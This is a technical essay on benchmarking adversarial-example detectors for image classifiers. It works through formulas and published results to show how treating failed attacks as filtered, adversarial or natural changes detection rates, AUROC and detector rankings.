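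These definitions don't directly specify how to label a failed attack. Once f rejects an input, the formulas don't depend on what the classifier would have predicted, so rejecting a fooling input receives the same penalty as rejecting a non-fooling one at the same distance. That is reasonable for judging a whole system, whose designers could have trained a better classifier. It is less fair to a detector attached to a fixed classifier, because the detector can only block a wrong prediction, not correct it.

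Accepting step 4 also doesn't commit a tester to filtering. Suppose a detector flags 360 of the 450 fooling inputs in the running example. If the tester discards the 550 failures, the detector handles 80% of the remaining inputs acceptably. If the tester keeps them and counts either decision as acceptable, the figure is 91% (910 of 1,000). Both calculations are consistent with the idea that the detector can't be wrong about a failed attack.

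The correct label therefore depends on what the detector is for and who bears the consequences of a rejection. The table is based on the assumption that the classifier's answer on the non-fooling input is right.

| Purpose of the detector | Label for a non-fooling input | Cost of accepting it | Cost of flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop wrong answers, where only the attacker loses from a rejection | Either | None | None |
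| Stop wrong answers, where a rejection affects legitimate users | Natural | None | Refused service or a manual check |
| Stop wrong answers, where rejecting small changes costs more than rejecting large ones | Natural for small changes, either for large ones | None | High for small changes, low or zero for large ones |
| Expose attackers | Adversarial | The attacker goes unnoticed and can try again | None if the alarm is silent; a visible one may help the attacker adapt |

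## How filtering raises or lowers a detection score

The label a tester gives to failed attacks changes the detection rate by an amount that depends on how often the attack fails and how differently the detector responds to failures and successes. If an attack produces N perturbed inputs, then sN of them are fooling inputs and (1 − s)N are non-fooling inputs. The detector flags a share D_f of the fooling inputs and a share D_n of the non-fooling inputs. Adding up the flags and dividing by N gives the detection rate with failures kept as adversarial:

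D_all = s·D_f + (1 − s)·D_n

A tester who filters reports D_f instead. The effect of filtering is the difference between the two rates:

D_f − D_all = (1 − s)·(D_f − D_n)

Filtering raises the detection rate when the detector flags fooling inputs more often than non-fooling ones, and lowers it when the detector flags them less often. The effect is small if few attacks fail. At an attack success rate of 99%, even a detector that flags every fooling input and none of the failed attacks gains only one percentage point. At a success rate of 11%, which Qin and colleagues measured for FGSM on one MNIST network, the same detector gains 89 points.

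Karkar and colleagues kept failed attacks in their tests partly because they considered this setting more challenging. According to the formula, whether it is harder depends on the detector. If a detector catches failed attacks more easily than successful ones, keeping the failed attacks makes the test easier.

### What the detector measures

Detectors that use the classifier's output tend to have a higher D_f than D_n, because a changed answer is part of what they detect. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies the image and adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. Suppose an attack makes the classifier give a cat photograph a 95% probability of "dog" and 5% of "cat", and smoothing the image swaps the two figures. The score is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the attack instead fails, leaving "cat" at 60% and "dog" at 40%, and smoothing restores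 "cat" to 95%, the score is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. The best combined detector that Xu and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 had a threshold of about 1.14, so it would flag the successful attack and accept the failed one. They note that their plots of natural and perturbed scores include failed attacks, and that the scores of successful attacks alone would be even further from those of natural images.

A similar argument applies to detectors that use the network's internal activations. Karkar and colleagues reason that a successful perturbed image starts close to natural images of one class and has to join the path of another class somewhere inside the network. At that point, it must move differently from the natural images it started near. A failed attack doesn't have to switch paths, so it may leave a weaker signal.

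Confidence is less predictable. The CIFAR-10 classifier used by Xu and colleagues had a mean confidence of 92.15% on natural images. Two attacks succeeded on every attempt, but the classifier's mean confidence was 98.22% on the outputs of one, by Carlini and Wagner, and 43.29% on the outputs of the other, JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels. A detector that flags low-confidence answers would catch many of the JSMA images but few of the Carlini–Wagner images.

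Such a detector could even flag failures more often than successes. An attack that stops just short of the decision boundary may leave two classes with similar scores, while one that goes well past it produces a confident wrong answer. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain that the Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting that limits how confident the wrong answer can be, so the attacker partly controls which of these happens.

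Detectors that look for traces in the pixels don't depend on the classifier's answer changing. FGSM moves every colour value by the same amount whether or not it fools the classifier, so such a detector should have similar values of D_f and D_n. Karkar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For a single-step attack on Tiny-ImageNet, their results imply that a detector based on image statistics flagged about 94% of fooling inputs and the same share of all perturbed inputs, while one based on activations flagged 84% of fooling inputs and about 80% of all perturbed inputs.

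Some attacks change the input more when they fail. JSMA keeps changing pixels until the classifier outputs the target class or the attack reaches its pixel limit, so a successful attempt can stop early while a failed one may reach the limit. Those failures could be the easiest perturbed inputs for a pixel-based detector to catch, in which case discarding them would lower its score.

### How two detectors can swap places

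Two hypothetical detectors are tested on 1,000 natural inputs and 1,000 perturbed inputs, 450 of which fool the classifier. Each detector flags 5% of the natural inputs. Detector A flags 90% of the perturbed inputs that fool the classifier and 50% of those that don't, as a detector that uses the classifier's output might. Detector B flags 60% of those that fool the classifier and 80% of those that don't.

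| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling inputs flagged | 405 of 450 | 270 of 450 |
| Non-fooling inputs flagged | 275 of 550 | 440 of 550 |
| Natural inputs flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Failures left out: detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Failures left out: false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Failures labelled adversarial: detection rate | 68% | 71% |
| Failures labelled adversarial: false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
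| Failures labelled natural: detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Failures labelled natural: false-positive rate | 21.0% | 31.6% |

The same detector decisions give different results under three scoring rules. With filtering, A leads by 30 points. When failures count as adversarial, B leads by three points, because its advantage on the 550 failures outweighs A's advantage on the 450 successes. When failures count as natural, A has both the higher detection rate and the lower false-positive rate.

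Changing the attack can also change the ranking, even if both detectors stay the same. A is 30 points better on inputs that fool the classifier and B is 30 points better on the rest, so if failures count as adversarial, the two tie at a success rate of 50%. If a stronger attack raised the success rate to 55% and left D_f and D_n unchanged, A would lead by 72% to 69%. A benchmark that counts failures as adversarial should therefore publish the attack's success rate, s, with its ranking.

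Labelling failed attacks as natural penalizes both detectors. Of A's 325 false positives, 275 are inputs that an attacker altered. Xu and colleagues object to combining these with false alarms on natural images, because catching a failed attack can give early warning, whereas an alarm on a natural image is always undesirable. The label also affects the threshold a tester would set. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over all 1,550 inputs labelled natural, a detector could flag only 77 of them. A currently flags 325, so its threshold would have to rise, and its detection rate on fooling inputs would probably fall.

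### How AUROC and FPR at 95% respond

AUROC follows the same formula as the detection rate. A random adversarial-labelled input is a fooling one with probability s and a non-fooling one with probability 1 − s, so:

AUROC_all = s·AUROC_f + (1 − s)·AUROC_n

AUROC_f compares fooling inputs with natural ones, and AUROC_n compares non-fooling inputs with natural ones. If detector A had an AUROC_f of 0.95 and an AUROC_n of 0.75, and detector B had 0.80 and 0.90, A would lead by 0.95 to 0.80 after failed attacks were filtered out. If failed attacks were kept and labeled adversarial, and 45% of perturbed inputs fooled the classifier (s = 0.45), B would lead by 0.855 to 0.840.

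If failures count as natural, the natural class is the one that is mixed. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,550 inputs labelled natural (about 65%) are unperturbed. The AUROC is then 65% of AUROC_f plus 35% of the probability that a random fooling input scores higher than a random failure. Suppose a detector separates perturbed images from natural ones perfectly, giving every perturbed image a higher score than any natural one, but its scores don't distinguish successes from failures. Its AUROC under this labelling would be only about 0.82.

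Researchers who study learning from wrong labels use the same kind of mixture. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a model in which each observed class is a blend of the two true classes:

observed positives = (1 − α)·positives + α·negatives

observed negatives = β·positives + (1 − β)·negatives

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) expands the AUROC version of this problem into four weighted comparisons, one for each combination of true classes. Two of them compare a class with itself and contribute an AUROC of 0.5, and another reverses the intended comparison. Collecting the terms gives:

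AUROC_observed − 0.5 = (1 − α − β)·(AUROC_true − 0.5)

This kind of mixing pulls every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so it can't change the detectors' ranking. This explains why *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) can recommend optimizing AUROC on mislabelled data without knowing how many labels are wrong. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar result but warns that the impurity still matters when data are limited.

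Keeping failures is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking of detectors if the failures look like random natural inputs. In that case, detectors with filtered AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.80 would score 0.70 and 0.64 at s = 0.45. The order would stay the same, but the smaller gap would be harder to see in a small test. In the example of A and B, the failures are altered images that the two detectors handle differently, so the order can change.

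When failed attacks count as adversarial, the FPR at 95% for the whole set isn't a weighted average of the values for its parts, because adding the failures moves the threshold. Suppose a quarter of the adversarial set is indistinguishable from natural inputs and the detector separates the other three quarters perfectly. The AUROC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, which looks respectable. But to flag 95% of the set, the detector has to flag the separated 75% plus another 20 percentage points from the remaining 25%, which is four fifths of the indistinguishable inputs. Natural inputs have the same score distribution as the indistinguishable ones, so the detector also flags four fifths of the natural inputs, and the FPR at 95% is 80%. A weighted average of the values for the separated inputs (0%) and the indistinguishable inputs (95%) would be about 24%.

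More generally, suppose a share q of the adversarial set looks natural to the detector and the rest is perfectly separated from natural inputs. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is then 1 − 0.05/q if q exceeds 5%, and zero otherwise.

| Share of the adversarial set that looks natural | AUROC | FPR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.950 | 50% |
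| 25% | 0.875 | 80% |
| 55% | 0.725 | 91% |

Raising the share of hard-to-detect failures from 5% to 10% lowers the AUROC by 0.025 but raises the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate from zero to 50%. A few such failures can therefore largely determine the false-positive rate, and filtering them out can turn a poor result into a perfect one. This jump does not occur when failures count as natural, because the fooling inputs alone then determine the threshold, and the false-positive rate is a weighted average of the rates for natural inputs and failures.

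### Failures that the attack returned unaltered

If a failed attack leaves an image unchanged and the benchmark still labels the result adversarial, the benchmark contains two identical images with opposite labels. A detector that classifies each image separately must give both the same label, so it gets exactly one right.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Take a balanced set in which every natural image is paired with the attack's output, and let p be the share of outputs that really differ from their originals. The detector can be right about both images in an altered pair, but about only one image in an unaltered pair. Therefore:

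accuracy ≤ p·1 + (1 − p)·½ = (1 + p)/2

If all 550 failures in the example were unaltered, p would be 0.45 and no detector could exceed 72.5%. Guessing at random on the identical pairs would not help, because a detector would still get half of those images right on average.

Karkar and colleagues may have reached this limit. They used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to test two detectors on a CIFAR-100 network trained to spread probability evenly over the classes it does not predict. Both detectors had an accuracy of 50.1%, which is what the formula gives if almost no image was altered. But they don't explain the result, and a detector that learned nothing useful would also score about 50%.

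The limit for AUROC is higher, because AUROC compares each adversarial-labelled image with every natural image and not only with its own original. An unaltered failure can still score higher than the originals of the successful attacks, which raises the limit to 1 − (1 − p)²/2, or about 0.85 when p is 0.45. To reach it, a detector would have to score natural images that resist attack above those that don't, a difference that has nothing to do with tampering. If its scores are unrelated to how well an image resists attack, the limit for AUROC is also (1 + p)/2.

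Discarding unaltered failures eliminates both ceilings, even if the benchmark keeps the altered ones.

### Which images survive filtering

Filtering out failed attacks also changes which original images the test covers. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) measure how easy an image is to attack by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. An attack that always found this perturbation would succeed at budget ε on exactly the images that need a change of ε or less, so the filtered set would contain only the images nearest to a decision boundary. Real attacks miss some of these images, but filtering still tends to favor images near a boundary.

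In tests on CIFAR-100 with FGSM, Raina and Gales found that the share of images on which an attack could fool the classifier depended on both the budget and the classifier. They called an image attackable if the perturbation needed to fool the classifier was below 0.05, and robust if it was above 0.39. A filtered test with a budget of 0.05 would therefore contain no robust images, and its detection rate would not measure how well the detector works on them.

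Different attacks ranked the images in almost the same order of difficulty. This suggests that switching to a stronger attack mostly adds harder images to the filtered set and keeps the easy ones. If so, the filtered results for two attacks can differ simply because one set includes harder images.

Xu and colleagues started every attack on MNIST from the same 100 images. FGSM fooled the classifier on 46 of them, while the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps, fooled it on 91. With 2 × 2 smoothing, the detector caught 73.1% of the successful FGSM images in the test half of the data and 27.7% of the successful images from the iterative attack. The iterative attack may well be harder to detect, but the two rates were also measured on different sets of digits. Comparing the rates on digits that both attacks altered successfully would show how much of the gap is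 due to the attacks themselves.

Filtering also complicates comparisons between perturbation budgets. Miller and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may be easier to detect, and that the detection rate and AUROC may both change with attack strength. In a filtered test, a larger budget makes the perturbations more visible and also adds images that lie further inside their class. The tester can keep the same images throughout by using only those that fool the classifier at every budget, but this excludes the most resistant ones.

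Differences between classifiers are harder to remove. Fewer perturbed inputs fool a more robust classifier, so after filtering, detectors attached to different classifiers are tested on different inputs even if the researchers used the same attack. Raina and Gales also counted the images that were attackable on all three of the classifiers they used to train their predictor. Restricting a benchmark to such images would test every detector on the same photographs, but it would favor images that are easy to attack even more strongly.

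### Detecting difficult images instead of tampering

Discarding failed attacks can raise the score of a detector that doesn't recognize tampering. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 natural images are easy for the classifier and 500 are difficult. The attack succeeds on 10% of the easy images and 80% of the difficult ones, so 50 + 400 = 450 perturbed inputs fool the classifier. Suppose also that a detector measures only how difficult the image is and gives the same score before and after the attack.

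If the tester keeps failed attacks in the adversarial set, half of the inputs in each set are difficult and the detector's AUROC is 0.5, as it should be. After filtering, 89% of the adversarial set is difficult but only half of the natural set is, so the AUROC rises to 0.69. If the tester also restricts the natural set to the originals of the 450 successful attacks, both sets are 89% difficult and the AUROC returns to 0.5.

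Echauz and colleagues make a related objection to the usual detection experiment, in which the classifier gets every fooling input wrong but rarely misclassifies natural ones. They argue that detectors rely on this difference in error rates and don't identify anything specific to an attack.

If a classifier is right on 93% of natural inputs, a detector that flags exactly the misclassified inputs catches every fooling input and has a false-positive rate of 7%, which gives a filtered AUROC of 0.965. Adding misclassified natural inputs until they make up half of the natural set would lower the AUROC to 0.75, because the detector gives them the same score as the fooling inputs.

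Such a detector would be useful for stopping wrong answers, but its high score would not show that it can identify attacks. Showing that requires a natural set with enough misclassified images to test whether the detector separates them from perturbed inputs that fool the classifier. Limiting the natural set to the original images from which the successful attacks were made is not enough, because the classifier may have labeled all of those originals correctly.

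Matching on the classifier's confidence alone isn't enough either. Raina and Gales found that a trained predictor identified attackable images better than confidence did, and concluded that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance from the decision boundary. Using the original versions of the perturbed inputs that survive filtering avoids having to estimate that distance.

### How many fooling inputs a test needs

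Filtering also leaves fewer images for estimating the detection rate. Xu and colleagues used half of their 100 FGSM images per dataset to set up the detector and the rest to test it. Their reported MNIST detection rates, such as 73.1% and 38.5%, match 19 out of 26 and 10 out of 26, so the test half apparently contained 26 images that fooled the classifier. The 95% confidence interval for 19 detections out of 26 is 54% to 86%, using the Wilson method.

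Differences between detectors are equally uncertain. Reducing the images to two bits per pixel gave a detection rate of 61.5%, apparently 16 out of 26, so the 11.6-point advantage of 2 × 2 smoothing amounts to three images. The one-bit version caught all of the successful FGSM images, but even for 26 out of 26 the interval extends down to 87%.

A tester needs many more attack attempts when fewer attacks succeed. Estimating a detection rate near 90% to within three percentage points takes about 384 fooling inputs, which means roughly 850 attempts if 45% succeed, but about 7,700 if only 5% do. Keeping the failed attacks would make the overall detection rate more precise but add no information about D_f, because the number of fooling inputs would be the same.

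## Experiments that kept or discarded non-fooling inputs

Three evaluations of image detectors handled failed attacks differently. Karkar and colleagues kept them and labelled them adversarial, Xu and colleagues scored them separately, and Granese and colleagues discarded them. The detectors all date from 2023 or earlier, but the papers contain enough figures to calculate how much the treatment of failures changed the scores.

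### Keeping the failures

Karkar and colleagues trained a network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, along with a regularized version of each that was penalized for moving its inputs further than the task required. They used 90% of each test set to train detectors and the other 10% to test them. They attacked every image in both parts and kept the failed attacks, so each part had as many perturbed inputs as natural ones. They repeated this for up to eight attacks per network and averaged the results over five runs.

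They compared three detectors. Their own, the transport detector, follows the input's path through the network. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's activations are from those of its training images. The scene-statistics detector uses only the image.

Their main results are accuracies, which can't be compared directly with the detection rates on fooling inputs that they report in an appendix. In a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of natural inputs that the detector accepts. The detection rate over all perturbed inputs is therefore:

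D_all = 2·accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, for example, the transport detector had 84.90% accuracy and a 4.0% false-positive rate, so it flagged about 73.8% of the perturbed inputs. The table gives the transport detector's detection rates for the unregularized networks, calculated the same way. Each cell shows the rate on all perturbed inputs, followed by the rate on fooling inputs.

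| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 97.6% / 97.7% | 97.9% / 98.2% | 94.4% / 95.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.8% / 98.3% | 98.5% / 98.6% | 94.1% / 95.0% |
| APGD (projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size) | 94.5% / 99.3% | 96.7% / 97.1% | 95.7% / 96.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.7% / 98.6% | 94.4% / 99.9% | not tested |
| AutoAttack | 79.7% / 100% | 73.8% / 100% | 69.6% / 100% |

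The rates on fooling inputs cover only images the network classified correctly before the attack. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects both failed attacks and images the network had already misclassified.

Karkar and colleagues write that their results show the test is harder when failed attacks are included. That is clearly true of AutoAttack, where the difference is 20 to 30 points. For the other attacks in the table, the difference is usually about a point or less, and never more than six.

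### Unaltered images from AutoAttack

AutoAttack's results may be so different because of how its source code builds the output. The program first copies every natural image into the output, then attacks only the images that the classifier still labels correctly, and replaces a copy only when an attack succeeds. An image is therefore returned unaltered if the classifier got it wrong from the start or if every attack on it failed. Karkar and colleagues used the original AutoAttack code, so unless they changed this step, their adversarial class contained exact copies of natural images.

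The unregularized CIFAR-100 network classified 74.38% of natural images correctly, so at most that share of AutoAttack's outputs could differ from the originals. Because a detector must give identical images the same label, its accuracy could not exceed 87.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the network classified 65.14% of images correctly, the maximum was 82.6%. The transport detector reached 84.90% on CIFAR-100 and 81.38% on Tiny-ImageNet. If it flagged every altered image, and flagged unaltered copies as often as other natural images, its accuracy should have been 85.7% and 80.4%, each within about a percentage point of the measured value.

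The results for the other detectors provide a further check. If the adversarial class is a mixture of altered images and copies, each detector's rates imply a value for the share of altered images:

share altered = (D_all − false-positive rate) / (D_f − false-positive rate)

The answer should be about the same for every detector, however good it is.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
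| Natural images the network classified correctly | 93% | 74% | 65% |
| Share altered, from the transport detector | 79% | 73% | 67% |
| Share altered, from the scene-statistics detector | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| Share altered, from the Mahalanobis detector | 81% | 80% | 70% |
| Share altered, from the transport detector trained on single-step attacks | 78% | 70% | 66% |

The detectors in this table caught between 74% and 100% of the fooling inputs, yet their results mostly imply similar shares. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, those shares are also close to the classifier's accuracy, as expected if AutoAttack fooled the classifier on nearly every image it had classified correctly. The main exception is the Mahalanobis detector's 80% on CIFAR-100. That detector may flag misclassified natural images more often than others, which would inflate the estimate.

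Initial errors alone don't explain the CIFAR-10 result. They would allow an accuracy of up to 96.3%, but the transport detector reached only 88.88%. For copies to account for the rest, about one image in eight would have to be both correctly classified and resistant to every attack. That would be surprising for an undefended network, because in tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, projected gradient descent with a similar budget left only 0.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. AutoAttack's success rate on this network would show whether copies explain the rest.

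The two detectors mentioned earlier, which were 50.1% accurate under AutoAttack, provide stronger evidence that adversarial images were copies of the natural ones. On the same CIFAR-100 network, the transport detector was at least 97% accurate against four other attacks, so it could learn to detect tampering there. In a separate AutoAttack experiment, both detectors had an AUROC of about 50% and a false positive rate of 95% to 96% at a 95% true positive rate, as expected when the natural and adversarial images are identical.

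AutoAttack could have filled the adversarial class with copies either by failing on nearly every image or by counting nearly every image as already misclassified and so attacking almost none.

The accuracy of 50.1% also helps confirm that the test sets were balanced. A diagram in the paper shows randomly perturbed copies in the test set, labelled as natural, which would make two thirds of the inputs natural. A detector could then have reached 67% accuracy by labelling every input as natural.

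### How the copies affect other measures

Copies also limit how low the FPR at 95% detection can go. Suppose 74.4% of the adversarial class is altered and the detector flags every altered input. To reach a 95% detection rate, it must also flag copies amounting to 20.6% of the class. Each of those copies has an identical original in the natural class, so the FPR can't be below 20.6%. Karkar and colleagues measured FPRs of 27.7% for the transport detector and 29.8% for the Mahalanobis detector in their separate AutoAttack experiment on CIFAR-100.

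The transport detector's AUROC in that experiment was 94.96%. This is below the limit of about 96.7% for an adversarial class in which 25.6% of the images are copies, but well above the 87.2% expected from a detector whose scores don't depend on whether the network misclassifies an image. The detector may have exceeded 87.2% because of its training data, in which misclassified images appeared under both labels, while correctly classified natural images appeared mostly under one. A detector trained on such data could learn to give misclassified images intermediate scores, which would raise its AUROC without helping it recognize tampering.

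Another table in the paper conflicts with this explanation. It gives an AUROC of 99.86%, which is above the limit, for what appears to be the same detector, network and attack. Either this test did not include the copies or the explanation is wrong for CIFAR-100. Copies are therefore a well-supported but unproven explanation of the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

The copies also matter for the paper's claim about regularization. Karkar and colleagues report that regularizing the CIFAR-10 network raised the transport detector's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over eight attacks. The largest gain was on AutoAttack, from 88.88% to 94.08%, and without it the average gain is 1.0 point. But the detector caught all of AutoAttack's fooling inputs both with and without regularization, and its false-positive rate fell by only 0.4 points.

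Nearly all of the AutoAttack gain therefore came from flagging more of the remaining perturbed inputs. If those were copies, the likely reason is that there were fewer of them. The regularized network classified one percentage point more of the natural images correctly, which would explain only half a point of the 5.2-point gain. To explain the rest, AutoAttack would have had to succeed more often on the regularized network, and the detector's accuracy would have risen because the network was easier to fool.

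### Two detectors that change places

The scene-statistics detector was slightly more accurate than Karkar and colleagues' detector under APGD on the unregularized CIFAR-10 network, although they describe theirs as better than both competitors throughout. The table compares the two detectors under APGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Detection rate, all perturbed inputs | Detection rate, fooling inputs |
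|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, transport | 94.1% | 6.3% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| APGD, scene statistics | 94.3% | 4.9% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, transport | 98.0% | 2.6% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, scene statistics | 93.9% | 2.3% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

Under APGD, the transport detector has the higher detection rate whether failures are kept or discarded, although discarding them widens its lead from 1 point to 3.4. The scene-statistics detector leads on accuracy only because it flags fewer natural images, so the treatment of failures doesn't cause the change in ranking. That lead is 0.2 points, smaller than the standard deviations over the five runs (0.4 and 0.5 points), so the two accuracies are effectively tied.

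The Carlini–Wagner results are a better example of a ranking that depends on which inputs the test includes. The transport detector leads by almost nine points when all perturbed inputs are counted, but the scene-statistics detector leads by 1.3 points when only those that fool the classifier are counted. The detectors' false-positive rates are nearly equal, so a difference in thresholds is unlikely to explain the reversal.

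The scene-statistics detector's accuracy in this example had a standard deviation of 9.2 points over the five runs, so one bad run could have lowered its average considerably. The CIFAR-100 results are steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and they follow a similar pattern. There the transport detector flagged 94.4% of all perturbed inputs and the scene-statistics detector 84.2%, but on fooling inputs alone the rates were 99.9% and 100%.

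### Scoring successes and failures separately

Xu and colleagues ran nine to eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. They set their detector's threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half. They left failed attacks out of the AUROC because "it is not clear what the correct output should be" for them, but reported how often their best combined detector flagged those failed attacks.

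| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

They were not surprised that the failed attacks fell between clean images and successful attacks. These images are perturbed, but the classifier's outputs before and after feature squeezing differ less than they do for a successful attack.

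The detection rates for failed attacks come from very few images. The published percentages match 13 of 65 images flagged on MNIST and two of nine on CIFAR-10. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 12% to 31% for MNIST and 6% to 55% for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the detection rate for failed attacks is clearly above the false-positive rate and below the rate for successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, nine images are too few to tell much about how the detector treats failed attacks.

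If the paper had labelled failures adversarial, these counts show that its detection rate would have been 88.0% on MNIST and 83.5% on CIFAR-10. Leaving the failures out therefore raised the MNIST score by ten points and changed the CIFAR-10 score by one. The detectors respond to failures in much the same way on both datasets, but about 13% of the attacks failed on MNIST and fewer than 2% on CIFAR-10.

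The large difference in detection rate between successes and failures on CIFAR-10 is also misleading, because most failures came from attacks that were hard to detect even when they succeeded. Over both halves of the data, 25 perturbed images kept their correct label: 15 from FGSM, eight from the basic iterative method and two from DeepFool. The detector caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of successful iterative-method images. If it had flagged failures as often as successes from the same attack, it would have caught about 36% of them, not 84.5%. With so few images, the observed rate of 22% is compatible with 36%.

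The MNIST results don't have this problem. The failed images there came from FGSM, the basic iterative method and JSMA, and the detector caught at least 97.9% of the successful images from each. It was therefore much worse at flagging failed images than successful ones from the same attacks.

### Feature squeezing against MagNet

Xu and colleagues also compared feature squeezing with MagNet, which trains a network to reconstruct natural images and treats a poor reconstruction as one sign of tampering. They adjusted feature squeezing to match MagNet's false-positive rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, then reported detection rates with and without the failed attacks. Readers can use those figures to calculate how many failed attacks each detector flagged.

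| | All perturbed inputs flagged | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feature squeezing | 69.08% | 78.75% | 3 of 65 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 91.77% | 95.61% | 43 of 65 |
| CIFAR-10, feature squeezing | 60.87% | 61.88% | 0 of 9 |
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 50.36% | 50.46% | 4 of 9 |

This comparison is especially useful because it changes only the treatment of failed attacks and keeps the detectors, attacks and false-positive rate the same. Feature squeezing checks for a change in the classifier's prediction, and it almost never flagged failed attacks at this threshold. MagNet flagged about two thirds of them on MNIST, probably because an attack can make an image harder to reconstruct even if it doesn't change the predicted label.

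Discarding failed attacks helped feature squeezing more than MagNet, but it didn't change which detector did better on either dataset. MagNet's lead on MNIST fell from 22.7 points to 16.9, and feature squeezing's lead on CIFAR-10 rose from 10.5 points to 11.4.

Weaker attacks might have changed the detectors' ranking on CIFAR-10. If both detectors had kept the same rates on successful and failed attacks, MagNet would have led over all perturbed inputs once more than about a fifth of the attacks failed. That estimate depends on just nine failed attacks, so the true threshold could be quite different. On MNIST, MagNet would have led at any attack success rate, because it did better on both successful and failed attacks.

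### Discarding failures when several attacks run together

Granese and colleagues attacked each natural image in several ways and grouped the attacks by norm and perturbation budget. They discarded the attacks that did not fool the classifier, then counted an image as a false negative if the detector missed even one of the rest.

As noted earlier, their formula for a true positive doesn't match this rule when read literally, because it requires both of these conditions to hold for every attack ℓ:

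f(x′_ℓ) ≠ y and d(x′_ℓ) = 1

Here x′_ℓ is the output of attack ℓ, f is the classifier, y is the true label, and d equals 1 if the detector flags the input. If three attacks succeed and the detector flags all three, but a fourth attack fails, the image is not a true positive. It isn't a false negative either, because that requires a successful attack that the detector misses, so the image is left out of the score.

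The condition that matches their text is:

f(x′_ℓ) ≠ y for at least one ℓ, and d(x′_ℓ) = 1 for every ℓ with f(x′_ℓ) ≠ y

Without the first part, an image on which every attack failed would count as a true positive, because there would be no successful attack for the detector to miss. The table shows how the two versions treat four images, each attacked in four ways.

| Image | Literal formula | Corrected condition |
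|---|---|---|
| Four attacks succeed, all flagged | true positive | true positive |
| Three succeed, all flagged | not counted | true positive |
| Three succeed, one missed | false negative | false negative |
| None succeeds | not counted | not counted |
| Detection rate | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The difference would be large in their data. In one group, they ran projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 under an L1 budget with four objectives. Raising cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true label. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the classifier's output has moved. Gini impurity increases when the output spreads probability over several classes.

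| L1 budget | Cross-entropy success | KL success | Gini success | Fisher–Rao success | Average successes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 31% | 27% | 25% | 1.28 of 4 |
| 10 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 43% | 2.24 of 4 |
| 20 | 95% | 61% | 64% | 52% | 2.72 of 4 |
| 40 | 95% | 62% | 70% | 54% | 2.80 of 4 |

At a budget of 5, the Fisher–Rao attack succeeds on at most 25% of the images, so no more than 25% could be true positives under the literal formula. Under the corrected condition, the limit is at least 45%, the success rate of the cross-entropy attack.

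The table also shows that filtering removes 55% of the cross-entropy attack's perturbed images at a budget of 5 but only 5% at a budget of 40. The scene-statistics detector's AUROC against this attack rises from 49.9% to 83.5% between those budgets. Larger perturbations are probably easier to detect, but more than half of the images in the budget-40 test were also absent from the budget-5 test, so the two scores alone don't show how much each difference contributed to the rise.

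Comparisons between attacks have the same problem even at a fixed budget. At a budget of 40, the score for the cross-entropy attack covers 95% of the images, while the score for the Fisher–Rao attack covers only 54%. DeepFool should rarely fail, but it succeeded on only 48% of the images, so its filtered score covers less than half of the test set.

### When the worst case scores better than a single attack

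Granese and colleagues noticed that detectors sometimes scored better under the strict rule than against a single attack. With projected gradient descent under an L2 budget of 2, the scene-statistics detector had an AUROC of 82.6% against all four objectives together and 79.5% against the Gini attack alone. This looks impossible, since a detector that flags every attack on an image must also flag the Gini attack.

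This result is possible only because the two scores cover different images. The Gini attack succeeded on 70% of the images and the cross-entropy attack on 94%. If the Gini attack fails on an image, that image is discarded when the Gini attack is tested alone, but it stays in the combined test if another attack fools the classifier. At least a quarter of the images in the combined test were therefore tested with only the other three attacks, which the detector handled much better, with AUROCs between 95.9% and 96.9%.

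A rough calculation gives a similar result. On the images where the Gini attack succeeded, the combined AUROC can't exceed 79.5%. If the additional images had an AUROC of 96.9%, the combined figure could reach about 84%, so the reported 82.6% is possible.

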